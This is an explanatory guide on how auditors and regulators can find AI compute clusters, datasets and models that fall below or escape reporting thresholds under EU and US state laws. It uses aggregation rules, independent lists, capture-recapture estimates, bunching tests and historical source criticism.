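# Auditing compute, data and model holdings that fall below reporting thresholds

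## What the reporting rules cover and what they leave out

Several governments now require organisations to report on the artificial intelligence (AI) models they train and the data centres they run, either to a public authority or to the public. Developers do not have to report models trained with less computing than a legal threshold, and operators do not have to report data centres below a certain size. Some models and sites are exempt regardless of size. The records therefore leave out some models and data centres by design, and may leave out others because of mistakes or dishonesty. An auditor who wants to know what is missing has to start with what the rules require.

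A *holding* is a stock of AI chips, a dataset or a trained model that a person or organisation controls. Engineers measure chips by speed, in floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) per second, written FLOP/s. Since chips differ, analysts convert mixed stocks into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip introduced in 2022) that would have the same capacity. Data-centre operators use electrical power, measured in kilowatts and megawatts. For models, lawmakers have settled on training compute, the total number of operations used in training. This total is written FLOP, which is easy to confuse with the rate FLOP/s. Datasets can be measured in bytes or tokens (the word fragments that language models read), but the law makes little use of these units.

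A *reporting threshold* is the size above which the holder must declare a holding or activity. An *exemption* frees a holder or use from reporting regardless of size. An *aggregation rule* determines which sites, companies or training stages are added together for comparison with the threshold. Press accounts tend to report the threshold but omit the aggregation rule, which often matters more.

### The thresholds in December 2026

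In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for providers of "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have heavier duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the numerical thresholds used in practice. A separate energy rule, the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), covers data centres.

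In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with a peak rate above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No federal statute had replaced it by March 2026, when Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the states as regulating "in the absence of federal legislation".

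The California Legislature passed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes is the same figure as in the revoked federal order. They did not adopt the order's threshold for computing clusters. California also has an older requirement to document training data, described in the digest to the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

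| Rule | Threshold | What stays outside | Applies from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text (an indication only) | Narrow models; models still in research; military use; open-source models, for some duties | August 2025 | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative (a presumption) | Models still in research; military use | August 2025 | European Commission |
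| EU AI Act, modified models | More than a third of the original model's training compute (an indication only) | Smaller modifications | August 2025 | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Smaller models | January 2026 | California Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two tests | Smaller models; firms that only use or host other people's models | January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
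| Illinois, SB 315 | The same two tests | Smaller models | January 2027; reports and audits from 2028 | Skadden, McDermott |
| EU data-centre energy reporting | 500 kW or more of installed computing equipment | Smaller sites; defence and civil protection | September 2024 | European Commission |
| California, training-data documentation | No size test; systems released since 1 January 2022 | Systems not open to the public | January 2026 | California Legislature |

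The Commission treats the lower of the two EU figures for models, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but there are exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train does not count if it only plays chess or simulates the weather, while an unusually versatile model below 10²³ FLOP does. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They do not have to notify anyone until a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold written into the Act itself. They then have two weeks from meeting the threshold, or knowing that they will, to give notice, and must state the compute to two significant figures. The only thing in the EU resembling a register of models therefore starts at a hundred times the general-purpose figure.

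The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has committed itself to enforcing the Act in line with them. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The duties on general-purpose models kept their start date of August 2025, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Commission has had the power to fine their providers since August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

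The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers far fewer models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the current number at "only a handful", with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers of these models have some duties whatever their revenue, but most of the obligations apply only to those with more than $500 million. An earlier draft of the California bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the California Assembly's analysis lists the increase among changes made to address opposition.

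Secondary sources on these laws need checking. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition of a covered model in place of the original one, which included an extra test of $100 million in compute costs. Skadden's July 2026 summary still attributes that test to New York.

None of the rules in the table measures a holding directly. The 500 kW threshold measures the electrical demand of equipment, so a hall of disk drives counts the same as a hall of H100s with the same demand. The model thresholds measure the work of training, so a company that holds a copy of somebody else's model, however powerful, generally has nothing to report. The rules cover datasets least. The EU requires a summary of training content from providers of general-purpose models, so the duty depends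 on the model's 10²³ FLOP threshold and not on the size of the dataset. California's documentation duty depends on when a system came out and whether Californians can use it. An organisation could collect an enormous dataset and, if it released no model, would not have to declare the data under either rule.

### Exemptions

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission reads "placed on the market" broadly, which narrows the exemption. The phrase covers models offered through a programming interface, as a download or in a chatbot. It also covers purely internal use if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The exemption therefore applies to a model that a laboratory keeps strictly for experiments,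 but may not apply to one that the company uses in its daily business.

Whether the reporting rules cover models kept in-house is disputed. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. According to OpenAI, a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Unreleased models can therefore matter a good deal, and an auditor cannot conclude that none exist just because the EU's records mention none.

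Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The 2023 directive behind the energy rule also excludes data centres that work exclusively for defence and civil protection. A defence ministry can therefore legally leave its cluster and the models on it out of the records under both laws. A developer that also sells the same system to civilian customers cannot rely on the AI Act's exclusion, because the system's purpose is no longer exclusively military.

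The open-source exemption applies only if anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute the model, the weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, and the provider does not charge for access in any form. A model released under a research-only licence does not qualify. An exempt provider need not draw up technical documentation or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

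The rules also give providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Until then, an older model with no published summary may be lawful, so the release date is the first thing to look up.

### From chips to FLOP to megawatts

The thresholds use different units, and an auditor who finds chips or a power connection has to translate. One multiplication does most of it:

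training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × useful FLOP/s per chip

The last term is the chip's theoretical peak multiplied by the share of that peak that training achieves. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a reasonable assumption is that training achieves about 40% of that, or 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, ten thousand H100s together perform 4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The Commission's example assumes 50% utilisation, which would shorten this to 23 days.

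Converting a site's power into compute requires one more assumption, that each H100 accounts for 1.3 kW, including its share of the server and network but not cooling. This matches the energy rule, which counts only the nominal demand of servers, storage and network equipment. A 500 kW site then holds about 385 chips. Running all year at the useful rate of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they perform 385 × 4×10¹⁴ × 3.15×10⁷ FLOP, or about 5×10²⁴.

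The same arithmetic gives the holding that each model threshold implies, depending on how long the developer is willing to wait:

| Training compute | In 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 96 H100s, 0.13 MW | 32 H100s, 0.04 MW | 8 H100s, 0.01 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 H100s, 12.5 MW | 3,200 H100s, 4.2 MW | 790 H100s, 1.0 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 H100s, 125 MW | 32,000 H100s, 42 MW | 7,900 H100s, 10.3 MW |

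A site just under the 500 kW energy threshold would need slightly more than two years to train a model that the Commission presumes to be a systemic risk, but only about a week to reach the lower EU threshold, for general-purpose models. A single server with eight H100s can reach that lower threshold in a year on 10 kW, so a register of data centres that starts at 500 kW is of little use for finding such models. The register is much more useful to an auditor at 10²⁶ operations, because a training run of ordinary length then needs tens of megawatts, and so a site far above the reporting threshold.

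These figures are approximate. If each chip accounts for 1 kW, the 500 kW site performs 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP in a year; at 1.6 kW it performs 3.9×10²⁴. Neither reaches 10²⁵, so the conclusion holds for this chip, but it may not hold for later ones. The 500 kW threshold is fixed, while newer chips perform more operations per watt, so each generation allows more training below the threshold. Lower-precision arithmetic has a similar effect, because chips perform it faster and the Commission counts every operation equally.

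### Four reasons why a holding is missing

A holding that an auditor knows about but cannot find in the record may be lawfully below the threshold. For example, three hundred H100s in a rented hall draw 390 kW, and their operator does not have to file an energy report. Most missing holdings are probably of this kind. Finding one adds to the auditor's knowledge of what holdings exist, but it is not evidence about compliance.

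An unreported holding may be *lawfully exempt*, as with a defence cluster or a laboratory model that never leaves the research stage. In these cases, size doesn't show whether the holding should have been reported, and the largest unreported holding in a country could well be legal. The auditor needs to check whether the holding is actually used as claimed.

A holding can also be *wrongly counted as below the threshold* because the holder added it up incorrectly, perhaps by leaving out a stage of training or treating one site as several. Carelessness and deliberate splitting look much alike in the record, but an auditor can catch both by applying the aggregation rule correctly to the holder's own figures and checking whether the total crosses the threshold.

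A *concealed* holding is one that the holder knows must be reported but hides. Recalculating the total does not help, because the holder's figures are false or missing. The auditor needs evidence that the holder did not produce, such as chip sales, electricity use or an employee's account.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries. Some of them may have had only older models on the market, and others may have thought their models were under 10²³ FLOP. It is often impossible to tell at first whether a company without a summary has a reason like these or has something to hide.

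### How aggregation rules decide between them

Suppose a developer spends 7×10²⁴ FLOP on the main training run, 2×10²⁴ on generating synthetic training data with another model, and 1.5×10²⁴ on fine-tuning. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discarded. If the synthetic data is private, the total is 1.05×10²⁵ and the developer must notify the Commission. A developer that forgets to count the synthetic data gets 8.5×10²⁴ and wrongly places the model below the threshold. If the synthetic data is publicly accessible, the Commission excludes the compute used to generate it, so 8.5×10²⁴ is the correct total and the model is lawfully below the threshold, even though the developer used the same chips and electricity.

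The rules also exclude compute used for failed experiments and safety evaluations. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model's declared compute excludes the compute used to train the larger one. A distilled model may therefore be much more capable than its declared compute suggests.

The Commission also accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. A provider that reports 9×10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17×10²⁵. An honest developer that used between 10²⁵ and about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP can therefore estimate a figure below the threshold through ordinary error. An outside estimate in that range should lead auditors to ask the developer about it, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence of concealment.

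The rule on modified models leaves a larger gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and an unconnected company trains it further with 2.5×10²⁴. The finished model has used 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP in total. But the second company has used only 31% of the original compute, less than the third at which the Commission would normally treat it as a provider, and the first company is not responsible for what others do to its model. By these figures, neither company has to notify the Commission. If the first company had done the extra training itself, the Commission would have counted both stages as one model and expected a notification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider, because the one-third figure is indicative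 and the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly.

If a modifier cannot know the original model's training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3×10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Under the state laws, the most important aggregation is between companies. California adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same control. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue is therefore a large developer if its parent earns $2 billion, while an independent laboratory with $400 million and an identical model is not. The total excludes investors that have a large stake but no control, so an auditor has to establish who controls the developer before calculating it. The test uses revenue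 from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing firm can stay below the threshold for a while after its current revenue exceeds it.

The Commission requires a separate report for each data centre location, even when one operator runs several in the same country, and does not add the sites together. An operator with ten sites of 450 kW therefore files no reports, despite a total of 4.5 MW. The building's operator is responsible for reporting, so a company that installs its own chips in other people's data centres does not report them, although the sites themselves may appear in reports. The Commission keeps the entries for single sites confidential and publishes only national and EU totals.

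The rule is hard to apply to buildings on a shared plot. The Commission allows a data centre to consist of "a group of structures", but it also recognises campuses that house several data centres, each with its own report. Three neighbouring buildings of 400 kW each must be reported if they count as one 1.2 MW data centre, but not if they count as three data centres, because each would be below 500 kW. Together they could hold about 920 H100s, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in under a year. An auditor who finds them missing from the database would first have to check whether they share a power supply, a computer network and an operator, since that may decide whether they had to be reported.

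## Testing whether a register is complete

Checking a sample of a register's entries tests its *correctness* (whether what it contains is true) but not its *completeness* (whether it contains everything it should). A regulator could choose twenty data centres from the EU's energy database, visit them, and compare the equipment with what the operators reported, but a data centre that never reported would have no entry to choose. Even if the regulator visited every site in the database and found every report accurate, there could be fifty unreported sites or none.

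Financial auditors also have to test whether records are complete. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a company that presents its accounts claims both that the assets in them exist and that nothing is missing. The two claims need different tests. Under PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor looking for omissions has to select from "a source in which the omitted items are included". For example, the auditor can look for unrecorded sales by checking whether each shipment in the shipping documents appears in the sales records.

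### Two directions of testing

To find omissions from a register, an auditor picks an asset that exists and looks for its entry. Starting with an entry and looking for the asset it describes catches invented or exaggerated entries. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence* describes both methods as ways to check a stock count. Accountants call the asset-to-register method a "floor to sheet" test, according to *Willis & Adams International*, a McGraw Hill teaching case about a warehouse.

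In the teaching case, the auditors select some items from count tags and trace them to the inventory report. This test would miss a crate that nobody had tagged. An auditor in a data centre can make the same mistake by choosing servers from the operator's floor plan, because servers in a room missing from the plan cannot be chosen. It is better to walk through the building and choose racks by sight.

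Auditors often cannot start from the asset itself, because nobody outside the company knows where it is, so they start from the traces it leaves in other records. *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015), from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, gives the example of a company that understates what it owes its suppliers. It explains that testing the recorded debts would be irrelevant, and suggests looking at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and records of goods received. Similarly, a company that leaves a cluster out of a declaration will usually still have paid for the chips, the electricity and the building.

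Sampling works well for checking an outside list of sites against the register. If 5% of the sites on the list are missing from the register, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. If the auditor samples one site in twenty and finds three that should have reported but didn't, the best estimate for the whole list is 60. These figures apply only to sites on the list, so an auditor may find no omissions because the list has the same gaps as the register.

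In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for AI rules, between developers who under-report a model's training compute and those who never declare the model. To detect under-reporting, they suggest calculating the compute once from the hardware and once from the model's size and data, and treating a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This check only works on declared models, so to find undeclared ones, the study proposes starting from the customers of cloud companies or from a map of large clusters.

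### The audits of US federal AI inventories

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked one of the few public records of AI use. Federal agencies must keep inventories of their current and planned uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies for the 2022 fiscal year. Twenty agencies reported a total of about 1,200 uses, of which about 200 were already in operation, and the other three reported none.

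Only five of the twenty agencies gave comprehensive information about every use they reported. The other fifteen agencies' inventories had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was still in planning. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Agencies blamed the problems on staff mistakes, different readings of the instructions and expected changes in a project's stage, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*.

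GAO arrived at the figure of fifteen out of twenty by comparing the reported data with the requirements in federal guidance. This comparison can reveal an entry with a missing field but not a system that nobody entered, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI the government failed to list. The three agencies that reported no uses had no entries to examine, but an auditor checking for completeness might well have started with them, perhaps by looking through their software contracts.

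GAO recommended that the fifteen agencies correct their inventories. In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, and GAO found that gaps remained. For a later report on generative AI, GAO selected twelve agencies that had publicly reported using it in 2023 or 2024, and reviewed inventories from eleven of them. The twelfth, the Department of Defense, is exempt from keeping one. GAO also based this selection on what agencies had declared, so an agency that used generative AI without reporting it could not have been selected.

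### Asking outsiders

Auditors can get information from outside a company by asking the people it deals with, a method they call *confirmation*. PCAOB's *AS 2310* lists debts among the items whose completeness confirmation can test, because a lender knows about a loan even if the borrower left it out of the accounts. For AI holdings, the equivalent of a lender is a chip supplier, landlord or cloud company.

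If an auditor asks a supplier to confirm that it delivered 400 H100s, the supplier may agree without mentioning another 2,000. The PCAOB standard describes an alternative, a blank form which the recipient fills in. The auditor would use it to ask the supplier to list every delivery of AI chips to the company and its affiliates in a given year. Blank forms tend to be more reliable, but fewer people return them because they take more work. Some auditors also send requests that need an answer only if the recipient disagrees. These provide much weaker evidence, since a recipient who doesn't reply may agree or may not have opened the letter.

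The auditor should send the request directly to the outsider and receive the answer directly, so that the company cannot alter either. If the auditor chooses outsiders from the company's own supplier list, a supplier that the company wants to hide will never receive a request. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should also consider outsiders' motives before deciding whom to ask. A lender wants its loan recorded, but a supplier that has been paid gains little by answering, and one that broke export rules has a reason to lie.

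### Independent lists

An *independent list* is a record that someone else made for another purpose, against which an auditor can check the register. Those most likely to help with AI holdings all have gaps:

| Independent list | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices for chips and servers | Who bought hardware, and how much | Second-hand sales; purchases through intermediaries |
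| Cloud companies' invoices | Developers that rent computing | Developers that own their clusters |
| Insurance schedules (lists of the property that a policy covers) | Where equipment is, and its value | Companies that carry their own risk |
| Leases | Tenants in other companies' data centres | Buildings that the operator owns |
| Customs entries | Importers of hardware | Domestic purchases; smuggled chips; later moves |
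| Grid connections | Sites with a large electrical demand | Sites with their own generators; small halls in large buildings |
| Model repositories such as Hugging Face | Released models without a published summary | Models that the developer never released |

Cloud invoices are unusually informative because they record use as well as possession. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they can easily calculate how many operations a customer has had available (Egan and Heim, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, 2023). But a developer can spread a training run over several providers. If it rents 4×10²⁴ FLOP from each of three companies, no single company's invoices will reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the total is 1.2×10²⁵. An auditor therefore has to add up each customer's invoices from all providers before comparing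 the total with the register.

For the largest holdings, public announcements may be enough to start with. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and note that few organisations have clusters large enough to train a model above the EU threshold. They also warn that a European regulator may be unable to get the relevant lists, because most data centres and chip sellers are outside the EU. Small holdings are harder to check because there are many more of them, and no insurer or grid company is likely to list a single server separately.

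Before comparing the register with outside lists, the auditor has to decide which sites should be in it by applying the reporting rule's threshold, exemptions and aggregation rule as of a fixed date. Addresses and company numbers are more reliable than trading names for matching sites, because one list may record the landlord, another the tenant and a third a subsidiary that exists only to own the building. Each unmatched site needs an individual check, since it may be below the threshold or exempt. The outside lists may also be wrong, so the auditor has to judge each one by who made it and why.

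### The data-broker comparison

The best documented comparison of this kind concerns data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information and must register in California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont. In April 2025 two civil-liberties organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, collected the states' records and looked for brokers that had registered in one state but not in another. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* reports that they merged five registers, including an older Californian one, and found 750 separate brokers.

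| State | Known brokers not registered there | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 524 | 70% |
| Oregon | 475 | 63% |
| Vermont | 309 | 41% |
| California | 291 | 39% |

The comparison produced a list of companies to investigate, which the organisations sent to the four states' regulators. The organisations did not claim that these companies had broken the law. A broker that sells only Texans' data does not have to register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may since have left the business. Such brokers correspond to AI holdings that are lawfully outside a register.

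In June 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025) gave Vermont's attorney general the names of 309 companies that appeared not to have registered as data brokers in the state. At least one was listed by mistake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later added that, according to Vermont's current records, InfoPay had registered in January, although it was missing from the data that the organisations downloaded in April. Nobody has published a check of every name, so the list's error rate is unknown.

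The comparison did at least point to a real problem. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reports that California's privacy regulator has since acted against several unregistered brokers and, in November 2025, set up a "strike force" to investigate the industry. The state's register also grew by nearly 100 entries to 522, though the published totals do not show how many of the newly registered brokers were among the 291.

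The method could not find a broker that had registered nowhere. All the registers depend on companies coming forward, and a company that ignores the law in one state may well ignore it in the others.

### Estimating how many sites are on neither list

An auditor with two lists of sites can estimate how many sites are missing from both. The method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

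Suppose an auditor has a list of 120 data centres from insurers and a list of 90 from grid companies, and 60 sites appear on both. Together the lists contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different sites. Half of the insured sites are on the grid list (60 out of 120). If the grid list contains half of all the other sites too, then its 90 entries are half of the total, and there are 180 sites in all. The general formula is:

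estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number of sites on both

The lists name 150 of the estimated 180 sites, so 30 are on neither. The auditor gets a number but no names or addresses.

The register can serve as one of the lists. If it is the list of 120, it contains 60 of the 90 sites that the grid companies know about, which suggests it is about two-thirds complete. The other 30 sites on the grid list are missing from the register but have addresses, so the auditor can investigate them straight away, unlike the 30 that appear on neither list.

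The usual formula for sampling error gives this estimate a 95% range of about 160 to 200 sites, which would put between 10 and 50 on neither list. If the lists had 12 and 9 sites and shared 6, the estimate would be 18 sites, with 3 on neither list. The 95% range for the number on neither list would run from none to about 7, so with a group this small the method cannot show whether any sites are missing from both lists.

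Mistakes in matching have a large effect. If the auditor fails to recognise ten of the sixty shared sites because their names differ, the estimated total rises from 180 to 216 and the number of missing sites from 30 to 56. Lists from different years cause a similar error, because a site that opened between the two dates can appear only on the later list, which reduces the overlap and inflates the total.

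The most important assumption is that a site's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. It fails when secretive owners keep their sites off both lists. Suppose the owners of another 70 sites have no insurance and generate their own electricity. The lists still contain 120 and 90 sites and share 60, so the estimate is still 180, but the true total is now 250, with 100 sites on neither list. The estimate would also be 180 if the true total were 1,000.

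The estimate is also too low if secretive sites are merely less likely to appear. Imagine 100 open sites, each with an 80% chance of being on each list, and 100 secretive ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, each list will contain 100 sites, and 68 sites will be on both (64 open and 4 secretive). The formula then gives a total of 147 sites, when there are 200. Together the lists contain 132 different sites, so the auditor would estimate that 15 are missing when 68 are.

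Other pairs of lists make the estimate too high. Leases cover rented buildings and property deeds show owner-occupied ones, so the two would share very few sites and the formula would give a huge total. Lists that could each include any kind of site are better.

A third list helps to check for these problems. If sites on the grid list that are also on the insurance list appear in customs records much more often than the other grid sites, insurance and customs are not independent, and the auditor can adjust the estimate or drop one of the two lists. More lists will not help with sites that appear on none of them, so it is safer to treat a capture–recapture total as a minimum when owners have a motive to hide sites. Comparing the number of chips produced with the number traced does not require a site to appear on any list, and random inspections can show whether exempt sites are what their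 owners claim.

### Looking for values that bunch below a threshold

Another test uses the sizes that people declare. If a rule applies above a certain size, some people will make sure they report a figure just under it. An auditor can look for this *bunching* by sorting the declared sizes into bands, counting the declarations in each, and using the bands further from the threshold to estimate how many to expect near it.

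Suppose a regulator surveys data centres of all sizes and, from the counts at other sizes, expects about 20 to have between 450 and 500 kW of computing equipment, just below the EU's energy-reporting threshold. Chance alone would usually move that number by four or five. If 35 sites report a figure in that range and unusually few report one just above 500 kW, the threshold is probably affecting what operators build or what they report.

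The test can detect bunching just below the reporting threshold, but it can't distinguish false declarations from innocent causes. An operator with 600 kW may declare 490, but another may legitimately stop at 490 kW to avoid the paperwork. Manufacturers may also sell equipment in sizes that happen to fall just below the threshold. Auditors can therefore use bunching to decide where to check meters and equipment, but not as evidence against any particular operator.

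In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that companies bunched just below that figure to avoid the closer scrutiny. The pattern was easy to measure because many thousands of Spanish companies report their revenue every year.

No one seems to have published a bunching analysis of AI models or computing clusters. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that compute thresholds could encourage developers to game them, but it offers no measurements, and Cohere is a company that the thresholds may affect.

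A register with a reporting threshold contains only the values above it, but a regulator needs figures from both sides to test whether it is complete. In the EU, the AI Office can ask providers of general-purpose models for the training compute in their technical documentation, so it could also collect values between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

There are also too few models to distinguish a cluster just below the threshold from chance. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10²⁶. Suppose there are 40 models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only about two would fall between 7.7×10²⁴ and 10²⁵, where the Commission's 30% margin matters. Four or more would fall there by chance about one time in five. The regulator would need to see at least six, which would happen by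 chance about 3% of the time, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The test should become more useful as the number of models grows. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. For now, a regulator with two or three models just below 10²⁵ FLOP would do better to ask each developer for its compute calculation and check whether it leaves out any synthetic data or fine-tuning.

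## Judging incomplete and conflicting records

A regulator that asks a developer for its compute calculation will receive a document the developer wrote about itself. Invoices, permits and press releases also come from people with their own purposes, and they often give different numbers. Historians have the same problem with chronicles and archives, and they handle it through *source criticism*, judging each record by its origin, its purpose, its closeness to events and its agreement with independent records. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Historical Criticism* describes the aim as "distinguishing the true from the false concerning facts of the past".

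### External and internal criticism

Historians in nineteenth-century Germany and France judged records in two stages. In *external criticism*, the historian establishes who made a record, when, and whether it is authentic. In *internal criticism*, the historian considers what the maker could have known and what they wanted readers to believe. An auditor needs both, because an authentic record can still mislead. For example, a company's purchase order for 5,000 chips may be genuine even though the company received only 2,000.

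| Record | How to check that it is authentic | What its maker could know | How its maker might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster log (software's list of jobs, chips and times) | Copy it directly from the machines; look for gaps in the job numbers | Every job that went through the scheduling software | Delete or rename jobs |
| Purchase order | Get the supplier's copy | What the buyer ordered, but not what arrived | Order through an affiliate |
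| Building permit | Get the local authority's copy | The planned building and its maximum electrical demand | Ask for spare capacity; describe the use vaguely |
| Press release | Find an archived copy with a date | Plans and targets, and sometimes current figures | Exaggerate to attract customers and investors |
| Model card (a developer's description of its model) | Look at the version history | The compute and data used in training | Leave out data sources or stages of training |
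| Staff profile on a networking site | Confirm that the person worked there | The person's own project | Inflate their role; leave out confidential work |

How official a record looks is a poor guide to its reliability. The historian E. Bruce Brooks warns that government announcements serve government purposes, and that the more official a text is, the more compromised it may be. Executives and lawyers may have approved every word of a press release about a new cluster, while an electrician's worksheet from the same building has had no such vetting. The worksheet is probably better evidence of how many racks have power, because the electrician wrote it to get paid for connecting them. A signed declaration to a regulator is also official, but it usually deserves more trust than a press release because a false declaration can bring a fine.

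A company may want to look large to investors and small to regulators. If it announces 10,000 chips but declares 3,000, the auditor should first check whether the two figures cover the same date, the same sites and the same owner. The announcement may include chips that the company rents or has only ordered. Similarly, an engineer whose profile mentions training a model on 16,000 chips probably knows the size of that job, but may not know whether the chips belonged to the employer or to a cloud company.

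### Sources that copy one another

Ten news articles that repeat one press release are no stronger evidence than the press release itself, so an auditor has to trace each number back to where it first appeared. Shared mistakes and identical rounding suggest copying. Three supposedly independent estimates of exactly 10,000 chips probably have a common origin, because separate counts or calculations would usually differ slightly.

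Some copying is harder to notice. Suppose an analyst estimates a cluster's size from the electrical demand in its building permit, a consultant repeats the estimate without explaining it, and an auditor then checks the consultant's figure against the permit. A match adds no evidence, because both figures come from the permit. A supplier's delivery note and a meter reading from the electricity company would be a much better pair, because different people made them for different purposes without needing to see each other's figures.

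### When silence counts as evidence

People often infer that something did not happen because they have not read about it. Historians call this the *argument from silence*, and it fails more often than it works. It requires that the record's maker knew about all things of a certain kind and meant to list them, and that the record survives in full. The *Notitia Dignitatum*, a late Roman list of offices, meets the first condition for provinces because it covered all of them, so a province missing from it probably did not exist at the time. But the absence of peasants' complaints from a kingdom's official papers does not show that the peasants were content, because officials could prevent publication.

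If a cluster's scheduling software numbers its jobs consecutively and the log runs from job 40,001 to job 52,000 without a gap, an auditor can be fairly sure that no other job went through the software in that period. If jobs 47,210 to 47,390 are missing, the auditor cannot tell from the log what those jobs were. Even an unbroken log does not record work started outside the software, so the auditor also has to know whether the cluster allows this.

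Most other records on AI holdings are too incomplete for an omission to be strong evidence of absence. A model card that does not mention a dataset is weak evidence that the developer never used it, because developers choose what to include. Omissions from staff profiles are even weaker evidence, since employers often require secrecy. The lack of a building permit is good evidence against a large new data hall in a town where every such building needs one, but not against chips in an existing warehouse. The three US agencies that reported no uses of AI for 2022 may not have known what software their staff were using.

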